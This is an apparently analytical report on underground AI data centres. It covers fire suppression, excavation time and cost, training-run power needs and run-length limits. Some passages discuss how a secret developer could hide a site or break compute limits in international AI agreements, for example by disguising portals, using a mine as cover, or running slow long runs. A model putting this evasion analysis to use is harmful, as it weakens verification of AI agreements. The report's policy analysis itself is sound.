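Air moving at 3 m/s could hold back smoke carrying about 80 MW of heat. This should be enough for the transformer fire described earlier, since burning oil radiates part of its heat directly to the walls, so the smoke carries only the rest.

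An airflow of 150 m³/s is three times the fresh air that staff need in normal operation, but even at a pressure of 500 Pa the fans would draw only about 0.1 MW. They have to keep running in hot smoke and need an emergency power supply that a fire in the electrical rooms cannot cut off. Escape doors should open without power.

The ventilation fans push all the smoke towards people downstream of the fire, so they need a door into a separate passage or a pressurised refuge. CERN puts pressurised safe zones at the bottom of its shafts, and its firefighters normally enter upstream of the fire.

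The halls are too large to protect in this way. A standard cavern has a cross-section of about 500 m², so moving air through it at 3 m/s would take a flow of 1,500 m³/s. Walls, fire-resistant floors and self-closing doors would have to confine the smoke instead, with dampers to close the air ducts and seals in every hole around a pipe or cable.

### Water or gas?

| Method | Cools the fuel? | Safe for people inside? | Main problem in a cavern |
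|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | yes | yes | wet equipment |
| Water mist | partly | yes | moving air carries it away |
| Inert gas | hardly | for a few minutes | displaced air; the fire can restart |
| Permanently lowered oxygen | no | with medical limits | constant nitrogen supply |

Sprinklers wet and cool the burning material. A strong system might deliver 12 litres a minute per square metre over 230 m², or 46 litres a second. The pumps that remove groundwater from a gigawatt site would already have to handle a flow of that order. To reduce the risk of leaks, the operator can keep the pipes dry until smoke detectors trip. Only the sprinkler heads near the fire then open, so most racks stay dry.

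Water mist consists of much finer drops than sprinklers produce, and they evaporate quickly in the flames. Evaporation absorbs heat and the steam displaces oxygen, so mist needs less water than sprinklers do. Absorbing 5 MW takes about 2 litres a second if all the water evaporates. Mist works well in closed rooms, but it may not get inside a battery pack. The operator would also have to stop the fans that cool the racks before releasing the mist.

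Inert gas, usually nitrogen or argon, puts out flames by diluting the oxygen. Lowering oxygen from 21% to 12.5% in one storey of a standard cavern would take about 11,700 m³ of gas, or around 500 large high-pressure cylinders. The same volume of air has to leave within a minute or two, because in a sealed room the pressure would rise by about half an atmosphere and destroy the partitions. In a surface building, a flap can release this air directly outdoors. Underground, the smoky, oxygen-poor air would fill more than 200 m of a tunnel with a 50 m² cross-section, so the builder would need a separate duct to the surface.

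Carbon dioxide can kill anyone in the room at the concentration needed to put out a fire. No gas cools a battery much, and thermal runaway can continue without outside air. If gas suppresses the flames while the cells keep producing flammable vapour, the vapour can build up and explode. After flames returned at Daejeon, firefighters separated the batteries so they could use water, according to Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. EPRI's *Failure Event* describes a 2024 lithium-ion fire at a Singapore data centre, which crews fought with sprinklers, four water jets and an unmanned robot. The fire significantly disrupted the servers, but nobody was hurt and the building had only minor structural damage.

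Holding oxygen permanently at about 15% prevents many materials from catching fire. For healthy people, breathing this air is similar to being at an altitude of about 2,700 m. This method makes more sense in a storage area that people rarely enter than in the main cavern, even a tightly sealed one, because technicians would go into the cavern every day to make repairs. If the whole 50 m³/s of fresh air had to be at 15% oxygen, the site would also need about 14 m³/s of nitrogen, which might take 10 to 15 MW to produce.

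Sprinklers with normally dry pipes are probably the best choice for the computer halls, perhaps with mist where water damage would be especially expensive. Gas systems are suitable for small, closed electrical rooms.

### Leaving the fuel outside

The most effective protection against a battery fire is to keep large batteries out of the caverns. The accelerators can do without backup power, and the load-smoothing batteries can stand on the surface, so only the emergency equipment needs batteries underground. Supplying that equipment with 12 MW for ten minutes takes 2 MWh, about a fiftieth of what the whole site would need for five minutes, and the builder can divide the batteries among several fire-resistant rooms. Lead-acid batteries would take up more space but are less prone to thermal runaway.

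According to the committee, the Daejeon centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, then put batteries in the computer halls after it introduced a cloud system in 2012. An underground operator would need to keep batteries out of the computer halls even as the site filled up.

Dry transformers insulate their windings with solid resin, so using them near the racks removes the oil there. They are common at 33 kV but unavailable at 340 MVA and 400 kV. For the main transformers, a designer could use ester fluids, which are much harder to ignite than mineral oil, or gas insulation, which Japanese utilities have used underground at about 300 MVA. Moving the main transformers to the surface would remove their fire risk from the cavern but expose them to attack.

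If the main transformers contain oil, sealing their hall could be a good defence. In a sealed hall the size of Dinorwig's, about 62,000 m³, a 90 MW fire would reduce the oxygen to about 15% in roughly 12 minutes and should then begin to die out. Nobody could remain inside, and the oil could reignite if someone opened the doors before it cooled. If fans kept supplying air, the fire would burn for hours.

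### Does fire limit the size of the site?

Solid rock between caverns is an excellent fire barrier because heat moves through it slowly. The table covers fires that destroy either a whole cavern or one of its four storeys, and is based on the optimistic layout with the racks spread evenly.

| IT power | Caverns | Computing lost with one cavern | Computing lost with one storey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 | 50% | 13% |
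| 300 MW | 6 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 GW | 19 | 5% | 1% |

A larger site would have fires more often because it has more equipment, but losing one compartment would shut down a smaller share of the site. The loss stays that small only if the compartments do not share vital equipment. The fire at Daejeon burned out one hall but stopped the whole site. Each cavern should therefore have its own power feed, air handling and coolant loop, with valves and switches that crews can reach from outside the cavern.

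Escape routes get longer as the site grows. The 19 caverns of the gigawatt layout form a row 830 m across. If the only way out were a 1 km access tunnel at one end of the row, the farthest workers would have to walk more than 1.8 km, which takes about half an hour at 1 m/s. A fire in that tunnel would trap everyone. Even a 100 MW site therefore needs at least two independent routes to the surface, with refuges between them, and a gigawatt site would probably need more. Each additional portal also has to be defended if the owner is worried about attack, or disguised if the owner is trying to hide the site.

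## How long would excavation take, and what would it cost?

Excavating a gigawatt site would take roughly three to four years and cost around $2 billion, about 5% of the price of the data centre inside it. For a commercial owner, the delay would cost more than the digging, because surface sites can reach a gigawatt in two years or less. Opening the caverns in stages or taking over a suitable mine would avoid some of that delay.

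### How much rock?

A very compact gigawatt design might have 60,000 m² of floor in caverns 10 m high, a volume of 600,000 m³. This floor area is only about twice what the racks and aisles need, so most of the transformers, pumps and other plant would have to stand outside or on galleries above the racks. A campus laid out as loosely as one on the surface needs several times more space. The 19 four-storey caverns of the optimistic layout total 2.0 million m³, and the 63 caverns at the Hong Kong ratio total 6.5 million m³.

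Crews also have to dig tunnels and shafts to reach the caverns. The best measured case is the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), which will detect particles sent through the earth from Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago. Its three new caverns are almost 1,500 m down in a former gold mine in South Dakota. Two of them are 20 m wide, 28 m high and 150 m long, close to the size of this report's standard cavern.

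The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 High Energy Physics Budget Request* gives required volumes for the three caverns totalling about 192,000 m³. The builders removed about 800,000 US tons of rock in all. If the rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, that is about 270,000 m³, so the tunnels, ventilation shaft and other spaces added about 40% to the volume of the caverns. The next table adds the same 40% to each design.

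| IT power | Compact design | Optimistic layout | Hong Kong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.08 million m³ | 0.3 million m³ | 1.0 million m³ |
| 300 MW | 0.25 million m³ | 0.8 million m³ | 2.8 million m³ |
| 1 GW | 0.8 million m³ | 2.8 million m³ | 9.1 million m³ |

In the optimistic layout, the 100 MW load needs about as much excavation as DUNE, and the gigawatt load needs about ten times as much.

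### Drilling and blasting

Crews usually excavate caverns in hard rock by drill and blast. A machine with several hydraulic arms drills a pattern of holes a few metres deep into the face, the wall of rock at the end of the tunnel. The crew fills the holes with explosive, withdraws and fires the charges in a timed sequence, starting near the middle so that the surrounding rock has space to break into. Fans clear the fumes. Loaders and trucks remove the broken rock, and the crew knocks down loose pieces, bolts the new roof and sprays it with concrete before drilling again.

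Most of these steps cannot overlap at the same face, because nobody can drill while a loader is in the way or fumes fill the tunnel. Suppose each round of blasting advances 4 m and a crew completes one round a day. A face of 75 m² then yields 300 m³ a day, or 90,000 m³ in a year of 300 working days. To go much faster, the builder has to work on more faces at once:

digging time = volume ÷ (number of faces × volume per face per year)

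At a new site, crews can at first dig at only one face per entrance. At 4 m a day, a 1 km access tunnel takes 250 working days, or about ten months. Once the tunnel reaches where the row of caverns will be, crews can branch off and excavate many of them at once.

Crews excavate large caverns in stages. Fermilab's *Excavation of massive underground caverns for DUNE halfway complete* describes how the contractor, Thyssen Mining, began each cavern with a small pilot tunnel along the top to check the rock and groundwater. Workers then widened the tunnel to the cavern's full span and secured the domed roof with anchors, wire mesh and sprayed concrete. After that they blasted down to the floor. This last stage is faster because the roof is already secure and the rock has a large open space above it to break into.

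If crews worked one face in each of the 19 caverns at the same time, excavating the 2.8 million m³ for the gigawatt load would take about 1.6 years after the access tunnel was finished, or about two and a half years in total. A larger site needs more crews and trucks, but the 100 MW and 300 MW loads would take about as long to excavate because they have less rock but also fewer caverns to work in.

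Hauling the rock would be a big operation, though not by mining standards. Nineteen faces would produce about 15,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill a 30-tonne truck every three minutes around the clock. The new level at El Teniente, the Chilean copper mine, was planned to produce about nine times as much ore each day. Anyone trying to hide the site would have to explain where about 7.6 million tonnes of rock came from, and a working mine would be the obvious cover.

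### How fast DUNE went

DUNE's excavation went more slowly than this calculation assumes. Thyssen started underground in 2021 and had removed about 395,000 tons by January 2023. The remaining roughly 400,000 tons went faster, taking about 13 months, until February 2024. If crews worked in all three caverns at once during those 13 months, they removed about 42,000 m³ a year from each, less than half the rate assumed above. At DUNE's rate, 19 caverns would take about three and a half years, plus ten months for the access tunnel.

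The depth of the mine explains much of the difference. Workers had to take their machines apart, lower the pieces down a narrow shaft and reassemble them at the bottom. All the rock went up a single shaft, then along a conveyor to an old open pit. Before starting on the caverns, crews also bored a 366 m ventilation shaft. They drilled a pilot hole about 35 cm wide, then pulled a 3.7 m wide cutting head back up it. Neidballa (2023), in *Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) Far Site Conventional Facilities (FSCF) Project*, a presentation by one of the contractor's managers, allowed about six months for the whole shaft.

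A shallow site that trucks can drive into avoids most of this. Excavation there should therefore be faster than at DUNE, but perhaps slower than one round a day at every face, because a zone of weak rock or an inflow of water can stop work at a face for weeks. A reasonable estimate for the digging is two and a half to a little over four years. Thyssen had about 115 people working underground on three caverns, so 19 caverns might need around 700, far fewer than the 3,000 workers at Abilene.

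### What a cubic metre costs

Neidballa puts the DUNE excavation contract at $204 million, which is about $760 per cubic metre of rock. The Department of Energy says the price at award was within budget. Construction management and preparatory work cost another $205 million, bringing the total to about $1,500 per cubic metre. A further $150 million was for fitting out the caverns. The caverns need only 10 MW of power and a cooling tower that can release 7 MW, so DUNE is a precedent for the digging but not for a data centre's power and cooling.

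Basic excavation can be cheap, as Norwegian tunnel prices show. *Publication 1* (2020), from the Norwegian tunnelling society NFF, gives prices of $600 per metre for a 10 m² tunnel and $1,200 for a 70 m² tunnel. That is $60 per cubic metre for the small tunnel but only $17 for the large one, because a wide face suits big machines. The prices are decades older than the publication, but even if they have quadrupled since, the large tunnel would cost about $70 per cubic metre before roof support, ventilation and pumping.

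Complete projects cost much more. Singapore reportedly spent S$950 million on the first phase of the Jurong Rock Caverns, or roughly US$500 per cubic metre of oil storage. The whole Intacture project cost over €50 million for 63,000 m³ of excavation, or about €800 per cubic metre. For a shallow site in good rock, $200 per cubic metre would be optimistic, while $1,500 should cover most difficult sites.

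| Price per cubic metre | Compact 1 GW | Optimistic 1 GW | Hong Kong ratio, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $760 (DUNE contract) | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| $1,500 (DUNE with preparation) | $1.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $14 billion |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a surface site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The gigawatt reference load also includes switches and management machines, so its equivalent cost is about $39 billion. Newer hardware may cost more. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of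 that would pay for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

If the computing hardware costs about $40 billion, excavating the optimistic layout would add about 5% at DUNE's contract price and about 10% at twice that price. Excavating the compact design would add about 3% even at $1,500 per cubic metre. Excavation for the optimistic layout would cost as much as the hardware only if the price reached nearly $10,000 per cubic metre.

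With the loose layout, however, excavation at the Hong Kong ratio adds 17% at DUNE's contract price and about a third at $1,500. That cost would give an owner good reason to put more of the plant on the surface or lay out the halls more tightly.

A cavern also lasts much longer than the chips inside it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the price of equipment spread over its working life. At the annual rate Epoch AI uses for buildings, a $2.1 billion excavation would add about $270 million a year, or 3%.

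### Building on the surface is faster

The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Colossus 2 shows that the fast end of that range is realistic. Epoch AI's records show no working capacity there in February 2025, but by June 2026 it had about 946 MW of IT power. It has since overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site, with 1,246 MW by Epoch AI's latest estimate.

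The size a cavern had to match would therefore keep growing during excavation. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site's IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, the ten-month doubling mentioned earlier. If that rate held over a four-year dig, the record would grow about 28-fold, and a gigawatt cavern started today would open when the largest surface site drew about 35 GW.

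That seems too high, because it is more than twice the upper forecast for a single training run in 2030. The trend is based on six records, and Epoch AI's range for the doubling time, 8 to 13 months, gives anything from 13-fold to 64-fold growth in four years. The sites that companies plan to finish in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend implies. A fit to the planned sites gives growth of 1.5-fold a year, or about fivefold in four years, which would put the record at around 6 GW. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, but a gigawatt cavern would be well behind the frontier whether or not growth slows.

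An underground site could have the same generation of chips as everyone else, because the owner can order the racks near the end of the dig. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. Power has grown more slowly, mainly because newer chips do more computing per watt. If both trends continued for four years, a gigawatt of new chips would do about four times as much computing as a gigawatt does now.

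### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates the cost of delay using a financial model of a 100 MW data centre over twelve years. In the United States, starting a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. Most of the loss comes from delayed revenue, since a new site of that size can earn nearly $200 million a month.

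If the loss grows in proportion to size, each year of delay would cost a gigawatt site about $5.5 billion, more than twice the price of the excavation. Paying double for the digging would therefore be worthwhile if the extra crews and entrances saved a year. This comparison is rough because the model depends on many assumptions about revenue and prices.

The loss would be smaller in countries where building on the surface is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, where grid connections often cause delays. A three-year dig could fit within Germany's 42 months with little loss. A government that wants a protected or secret site might also care less about revenue, though it would still have to accept falling behind.

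### Digging ahead and filling in stages

An owner can avoid the delay by digging before anyone needs the space. Chips account for most of the cost of a data centre and arrive last, so an empty cavern ties up relatively little money. Holding a finished gigawatt cavern for a year would cost the $270 million calculated above, about a twentieth of the cost of opening a year late.

It is hard to know what to dig because rack designs are changing. Foxconn's estimate implies racks that each draw roughly twice the power of those in the reference load, so a gigawatt would need about half as many. Caverns designed for today's racks would have spare floor space in a few years, but might need larger pipes and heavier cables. A sensible builder would leave plenty of room for the pipes and cables, because widening a tunnel is much harder once it is full of working equipment.

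Filling the caverns in stages is less risky. If crews focused on two caverns once the access tunnel reached them, they could finish both about two years after breaking ground. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a surface building takes about 150 days after its roof is complete. At the same pace underground, the first 100 MW could start running about two and a half years after the dig began. By comparison, Abilene's first 147 MW took 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

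The computers would then have to run while crews blasted the next caverns, so the site would need limits on vibration as well as the separate air supply described earlier. DUNE is some precedent for digging beside delicate equipment. It shares its level of the mine with other physics experiments, and its builders installed blast doors before the main excavation.

### What an old mine saves

Using an existing mine can avoid excavation entirely. Springfield Underground already has enough floor space for about 800 MW in the optimistic case, and trucks can drive in. A developer using that much space would save at least two years and, at DUNE's contract price, more than $1.5 billion.

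Not every mine offers such a saving. The one that houses DUNE had more than 370 miles (about 600 km) of underground passages, according to the trade magazine Construction Equipment Guide, but the experiment still needed three new caverns because the gold miners had followed narrow bodies of ore and had no reason to dig halls 20 m wide. The excavated rock could go into the open pit, and the old shafts and hoists were useful but needed a great deal of repair. Alberici's *Long Baseline Neutrino Facility Far Site Facilities Excavation* describes reinforcing the tower above the shaft with nearly 1,000 pieces of steel and clearing out rock chutes unused since 2001. Including this preparation, work at the site lasted from early 2019 to February 2024, according to Sanford Lab's *Largest neutrino experiment in the U.S. wins Project of the Year Award*.

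Even a spacious, shallow mine lacks most of what a data centre needs. The developer would still have to bring in a high-voltage supply, build an outlet for the heat and install kilometres of pipe. The roof may need more bolts, and the open rooms would need fire walls and protection from damp. If the power connection takes longer than all of this work, using a mine saves money but no time. Lefdal has had dozens of halls ready since it opened in 2017, but its operating capacity has grown by only about 4 MW a year on average.

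## What changes if the run is smaller or slower?

A training run about as large as the biggest of 2025 would need only 33 MW of current hardware if it ran for a year. Lefdal already has slightly more than that in operation. But if a run would take longer than eight or nine months, its owner would usually do better to start later with newer chips and better algorithms. If an international agreement limited the size of everyone else's runs, a run that broke the limit could need far less power, in some cases less than a megawatt.

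The time a run takes is:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and 40% is a common assumption. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half the eight-bit speed that defines an H100-equivalent. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. It would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 3, in 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days.

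A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same chips about four years, or 145 days with a million of them. The largest runs should reach that size around the start of 2027 if they keep growing fourfold a year.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main stage of training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. It assumes 20% or less for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of that stage running the model rather than adjusting it. At 20%, a run takes twice as long as at 40%. Eight-bit arithmetic could cut the time by up to half.

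### From chips to megawatts

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the power of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Switches and management machines add 14%, which brings the IT power to about 1.45 kW per chip. Using the same ratio as for the reference loads, current hardware needs about 0.83 kW to do the same computing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 145 MW, and its equivalent in current chips about 83 MW. A cluster of a million H100s needs about 1.45 GW, and its equivalent about 830 MW.

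Berg and Ho also project that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW in 2027, or 0.27 kW each, which is probably too low. They seem to have scaled the power down to match 40% utilisation, but a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic draws much more than 40% of its maximum power.

The next table uses current hardware at 40% utilisation and the optimistic cavern layout.

| IT power | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Floor space | Cooling water at a 10 °C rise | Rock to excavate |
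|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 12 days | 121 days | 300,000 m² | 24 m³/s | 2.8 million m³ |
| 300 MW | 40 days | 1.1 years | 90,000 m² | 7.2 m³/s | 0.8 million m³ |
| 100 MW | 121 days | 3.3 years | 30,000 m² | 2.4 m³/s | 0.3 million m³ |
| 33 MW | 1 year | 10 years | 10,000 m² | 0.8 m³/s | 0.09 million m³ |
| 10 MW | 3.3 years | 33 years | 3,000 m² | 0.24 m³/s | 0.03 million m³ |

An independent estimate gives similar speeds. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so under the table's assumptions a 321 MW site could do about 19 a month.

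The computers use about 290 GWh for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in every row, however slowly the run goes. But a slower run releases its heat at a lower rate, so it needs less cooling capacity. If regulators let a river warm by 3 °C, the 33 MW site needs a river flow of only 2.6 m³/s, compared with 80 m³/s for a 1 GW site.

Repairs get easier too. At the failure rates IBM reported, the 33 MW site would lose three to seven computing trays a day. The total number of faults over the run should be about the same at any size, since fewer chips run for more days. But each fault interrupts a smaller cluster, so each restart wastes less computing.

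Some requirements hardly shrink with the size of the run. Even a small site needs two ways out, and two 1 km tunnels, each 50 m² in cross-section, would add 100,000 m³ of excavation, more than the table's figure for the entire 33 MW site. This makes an existing mine especially attractive for a small load. The 33 MW site would also fit in one four-storey cavern, where a single fire could stop the whole run.

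The equipment on the surface becomes ordinary at around 1 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, notes that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site can use an air-cooled chiller like those in hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the computers fit in a 12 m container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, though that figure comes from a single study.

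A small load in a large old mine might not need an outlet for its heat. DeepSeek's V3 run drew about 3 MW. Rock could absorb that heat for 90 days if about 0.28 km² of its surface stayed 20 °C above its natural temperature. The floor and roof of Springfield Underground have a combined area of about 0.48 km². However, the operator would have to spread the heat evenly through the mine, and the other tenants would have to leave.

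### How long is too long?

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants the most computing by a deadline. Starting early leaves more time for training, but starting late means buying better chips. If the computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, then:

computing by the deadline = initial speed × e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)

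A training run that must end by a fixed date completes the most computation if it lasts 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate at which chips improve. In 2022 that rate was about 0.28, so the best length was 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait before starting, because they reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of capability. Including them shortened the best run to 1.2 years.

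Sevilla and colleagues found that rising budgets would shorten the limit on run length further, to 6.5 months. But a developer who can add chips during the run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, and in May 2026 they added a calculation for that case, which gives 10.2 months. Using newer data on chips and algorithms, Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate they would reach Epoch AI's limit around May 2027.

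In these estimates, money is the scarce resource. In a finished cavern, power and cooling are fixed, so the chips' energy efficiency matters more than their price. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. A broader set of chips has improved more slowly, at 26% a year.

A 40% yearly gain from chips corresponds to a g of 0.34, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms corresponds to 1.10. Together they give a best run length of 1 ÷ 1.44 years, or a little over eight months. Using 26% for the chips makes it nine months. Algorithms affect the result far more than chips do, and their rate of improvement is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's own range is twofold to sixfold.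 With chips still improving 40% a year, that range puts the best run length between about 6 and 12 months.

Suppose the owner of a 100 MW cavern wants a model that would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. A run started now would take 3.3 years. If the owner waited a year, an equally capable model would need a third of the FLOP, and new chips would do 1.4 times as much computing on the same power. The run would then take a little over nine months and finish 1.8 years from now, a year and a half sooner than the run started now.

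The calculation does not depend on the cavern's size, so a small site has the same limit on run length as a large one. In eight and a half months, current hardware could do about 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 MW, 10²⁷ at 100 MW, 3 × 10²⁷ at 300 MW and 10²⁸ at a gigawatt. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* gives 10²⁶ FLOP as a round number for recent frontier runs, though the largest are several times bigger.

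A cavern with fixed power would soon fall behind, even if its owner kept replacing the chips. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month, or about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 100 MW site would need nearly 3.3 years to do that much computing with today's chips.

The eight-month limit assumes steady progress and an algorithm that the developer fixes at the start, so it is not strict. A developer who could improve the method or replace racks partway through would lose less by starting early. But Sevilla and colleagues point out that breakdowns and uncertainty about future progress favour shorter runs.

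Hardware failure also becomes a serious problem in a very long run. If 2–5% of the original hardware fails each month, 22–46% will have failed after a year and 52–84% after three years. An ordinary owner can return failed hardware to the vendor, but a secret owner may have to stockpile spares before starting the run.

Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI looked at five designs released since Nvidia's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A three-year run on newly released chips would therefore finish about a year before other developers stopped using that design for their largest models.

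### What if everyone else has to stay small?

The case against a long run depends on competitors continuing to improve. An agreement to limit AI development would change that, and would also change what counts as "frontier". Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for such agreements, four of which limit the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Limit on a run | Proposals | Time on 10,000 H100s (about 14.5 MW) | IT power to reach it in 100 days on current hardware |
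|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 3 days | 0.24 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 29 days | 2.4 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 7.9 years | 240 MW |

Even H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month on less power than Lefdal already supplies. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would need a much larger site than anyone has built underground, unless its owner accepted a long training time.

The two proposals with the highest limit also cap a cluster's speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and the other at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to peak 16-bit speed, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 8 and 83 MW with current hardware. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 7.9 years under the lower cap, so the speed cap would be the effective limit. The same run would take about nine and a half months under the higher cap. On that reading, the largest practical run under either agreement would fit within the 100 MW reference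 load.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, proposes the lowest limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, so the limit should be well below today's frontier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

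MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the smallest cluster that would be monitored under its draft, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That implies each chip achieves 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, for instance with eight-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. At the lower speed assumed in this report, the run would take about five years. In either case the servers would draw only about 20 kW, so an ordinary basement could power and cool them.

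But breaking a low limit would not by itself produce a leading model. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, including some that took hundreds of times more computing than the new limit. A secret run of slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, using the same algorithms, would produce a worse model than those everyone else could use legally.

A developer could gain an advantage with less compute by further training an existing model. MIRI's draft limits such training to 10²³ FLOP. Even at 10% utilisation, 1,000 H100s drawing about 1.5 MW would reach that limit in 12 days.

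A secret developer could also use better algorithms. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors must watch, according to MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sudden advances could be harder to plan for. By one estimate cited in the proposal, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold by itself.

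At today's efficiency, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 1.2 GW to finish in 100 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years an equally capable model would need about 45 MW, roughly the size of Lefdal, even without newer chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past techniques researchers could still have discovered under various caps on computing power, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well.

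If those restrictions worked, they would remove the main reason to keep a run short. With no progress in algorithms but chips still improving by 40% a year, the best run length would rise from eight months to about three years. If the owner could not get new chips either, there would be no reason to wait for better ones, and the run could continue for as long as the hardware and spares lasted. A three-year run at 33 MW could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the owner could replace every failed part. Someone cheating on a successful agreement might therefore accept a much slower run than any commercial developer would.

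### The computing around the final run

Besides the final training run, developers run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese developers over roughly the following year, the shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

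At those shares, a developer that used 33 MW for a year-long final run would need about 110 to 310 MW more for the rest of its research that year. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. But idle chips still need floor space and a power connection, so spending is a better guide than FLOP to the size of the site.

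A developer that copies others might need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI concludes that what such companies learn from leading developers has not removed the cost of experimenting.

The experiments can run in a different place from the final run. An owner worried about attack could do them on the surface and save the protected space for the final run. A secret project could do small experiments elsewhere if the agreement allowed them, or start from methods that others had published. If it had to hide all its research, it would need about 150 to 340 MW in total, even though the final run would need only 33 MW.

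## Could the run be spread across many caverns?

Yes, caverns within a few kilometres of each other can work as a single cluster, as neighbouring buildings already do on the surface. Sites hundreds of kilometres apart can also share a run if the owner lays dedicated fibre between them or uses newer methods that exchange much less data. Dividing a gigawatt among several sites makes it easier to find suitable rivers and grid connections, but it does not reduce the total power or heat, and each site needs its own tunnels, exits, staff and spare equipment.

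### Caverns a few kilometres apart

At today's speeds, copper cables carry signals between accelerators for only a metre or two, so engineers use them mainly inside the rack. Between racks, signals usually travel as light through optical fibre. Standard optical modules have ranges from about 100 m to 10 km, so they can connect two halls separated by a 25 m pillar of rock.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so it would cross the 830 m row of caverns in the optimistic gigawatt layout in about 4 microseconds, and a 5 km gap between two groups of caverns in about 25 microseconds. A training step, which processes one batch of data and updates the model, takes about 20 seconds in a Meta cluster of nearly 100,000 accelerators. But chips that share one copy of a model exchange data many times within a step, so even small delays add up.

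Meta's method for handling these delays would suit a group of caverns. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators has to occupy several buildings, which Meta connects in one network. A message takes about 30 times as long to travel between buildings as within a rack, and the links between buildings can carry only about a third of the traffic the accelerators could send. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building and exchanges results between buildings only once per step.

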